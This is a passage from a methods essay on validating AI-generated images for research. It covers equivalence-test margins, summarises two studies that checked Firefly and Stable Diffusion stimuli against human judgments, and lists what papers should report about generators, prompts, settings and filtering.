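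Small margins require many images. Lakens gives sample sizes for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when there is truly no difference. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations requires 429 independent observations per group, a margin of 0.5 requires 70, and a margin of 0.8 requires 28. The set of 1,000 images from 5 prompts is equivalent to only about 16 independent observations, which is too few for any of these margins.

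When neither theory nor practice suggests a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough data to detect. This is a poor choice here because it gives small studies the widest margins. A better margin is the disagreement between two photographic sources. The researcher can compute r for many pairs of animals in each source and use the typical difference between the sources as Δ. If replacing photographs with generated images changes r by less than switching photographic sources does, the generated images are good enough for most purposes.

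The sources should be large, since random error in small ones would inflate their disagreement and make the test too easy to pass. They should also be separate. Astolfi and colleagues found a similarity of 0.74 among photographs of a concept, but this is a less useful yardstick because it compares photographs within a single set. Finally, the margin must be smaller than the effect being tested. If r is 0.6 and the photographic sources typically differ by 0.5, nearly any generated set would pass, but one couldn't establish even from photographs that huskies are unusually close to wolves.

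### Checks by people

Vision scientists face a similar problem when they show generated images to people, and two recent image sets show how they check for it. Campbell, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) needed images of household objects for memory experiments with younger and older adults (*Development and validation of an AI-generated real-world object stimuli set*). They generated the images with Adobe Firefly, usually prompting it for a "typical" item in light grey, seen from the front or side against plain white. They kept the best of the four images Firefly returned each time and ended up with 200 objects.

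They then showed the images to 45 people aged 18 to 35 and 45 aged 65 to 82. Each person saw 80 objects at random, typed a name for each, and rated its realism and familiarity from 1 to 5. On average, people named 94% of the objects correctly and rated them 4.43 for realism and 4.42 for familiarity. For twelve of the objects, only 30% to 73% of people gave the correct name. The researchers published the scores for each object so that others can leave out those that scored poorly.

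Campbell and colleagues found no significant differences between the age groups and suggest that both groups saw the objects similarly. But their Bayes factor for familiarity means that the data fit no difference only about twice as well as a difference. The 90% interval for the difference in familiarity runs from about −0.04 to 0.30 points, so an equivalence test would fail with any margin below 0.3.

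This is good evidence that the objects are recognisable. But the set has only one image per object, chosen as the best of four from a prompt that often asked for something typical, so it can't show how much real kettles vary. A researcher who checked the twelve animals this way would catch images of the wrong species but could still have a set of huskies that vary very little.

Pettini, Bogler and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and perceptual scaling of high-resolution naturalistic images using Stable Diffusion*, checked similarities between images rather than between names. They wrote one prompt for each of 108 scenes, such as a fish on a coral reef, and generated 60 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion XL. From each set of 60, they picked two fairly similar images, then generated 200 more by gradually changing the starting noise from that of one image to that of the other. They used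 LPIPS, a model of visual similarity, to help choose ten images per scene that become steadily less like the first.

The researchers then asked 1,113 people which of two images looked more like a third. The order based on these answers had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the model's order, and the final sets use the people's order. In a memory test, another 240 people saw an image, waited eight seconds, and tried to tell it from another image of the same scene. They did worst when the two images were close together in the order and best when they were far apart, so the order also predicted accuracy in a different task.

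The check covers only images of the same scene. Pettini and colleagues warn that LPIPS scores are harder to interpret across scenes, so their result doesn't justify using LPIPS to compare a husky with a wolf. But their task would suit that comparison. If people looking at photographs also judge huskies to be more like wolves than like foxes, that supports the explanation that huskies and wolves really look alike.

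### What a paper should report

Campbell and colleagues recommend reporting the generator's name and version, the prompts and the settings. They made most of the objects in their own set with Firefly's second image model and some with its third, which was much better at electrical products. If the kettles came from the third model and the teddy bears from the second, some of the difference between the two classes could come from the version. Khan and colleagues ran two of their generators with weights compressed to 4 bits, which could change the images slightly, so the name and version may not be enough. A provider may alter or withdraw a commercial generator, so publishing the images is the only reliable way to let others repeat an analysis that uses one.

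The prompts should appear in full, including any text a rewriter added, along with the number of images from each. Readers also need the guidance scale, the number of steps, the image size and the seeds, because these settings can change a class as much as switching generators can. Khan and colleagues stored the prompt, seed, class, time and generator with every image. This information takes almost no effort to record during generation and is often impossible to reconstruct later.

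A paper should describe its filters in as much detail as its prompts. It should name any model that filtered the images, give the model's threshold, describe what people looked for when they rejected images by hand, and report rejection rates for each class. Pettini and colleagues excluded 3.3% of their images for visible faults and later replaced 12.4% of the interpolated ones. Giraffes had the highest exclusion rate, often because they had the wrong number of legs. Pettini and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria were rather subjective.

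It is best to publish the rejected images too. If someone discarded the huskies that looked most like wolves, other researchers could put them back and see how much r changes.
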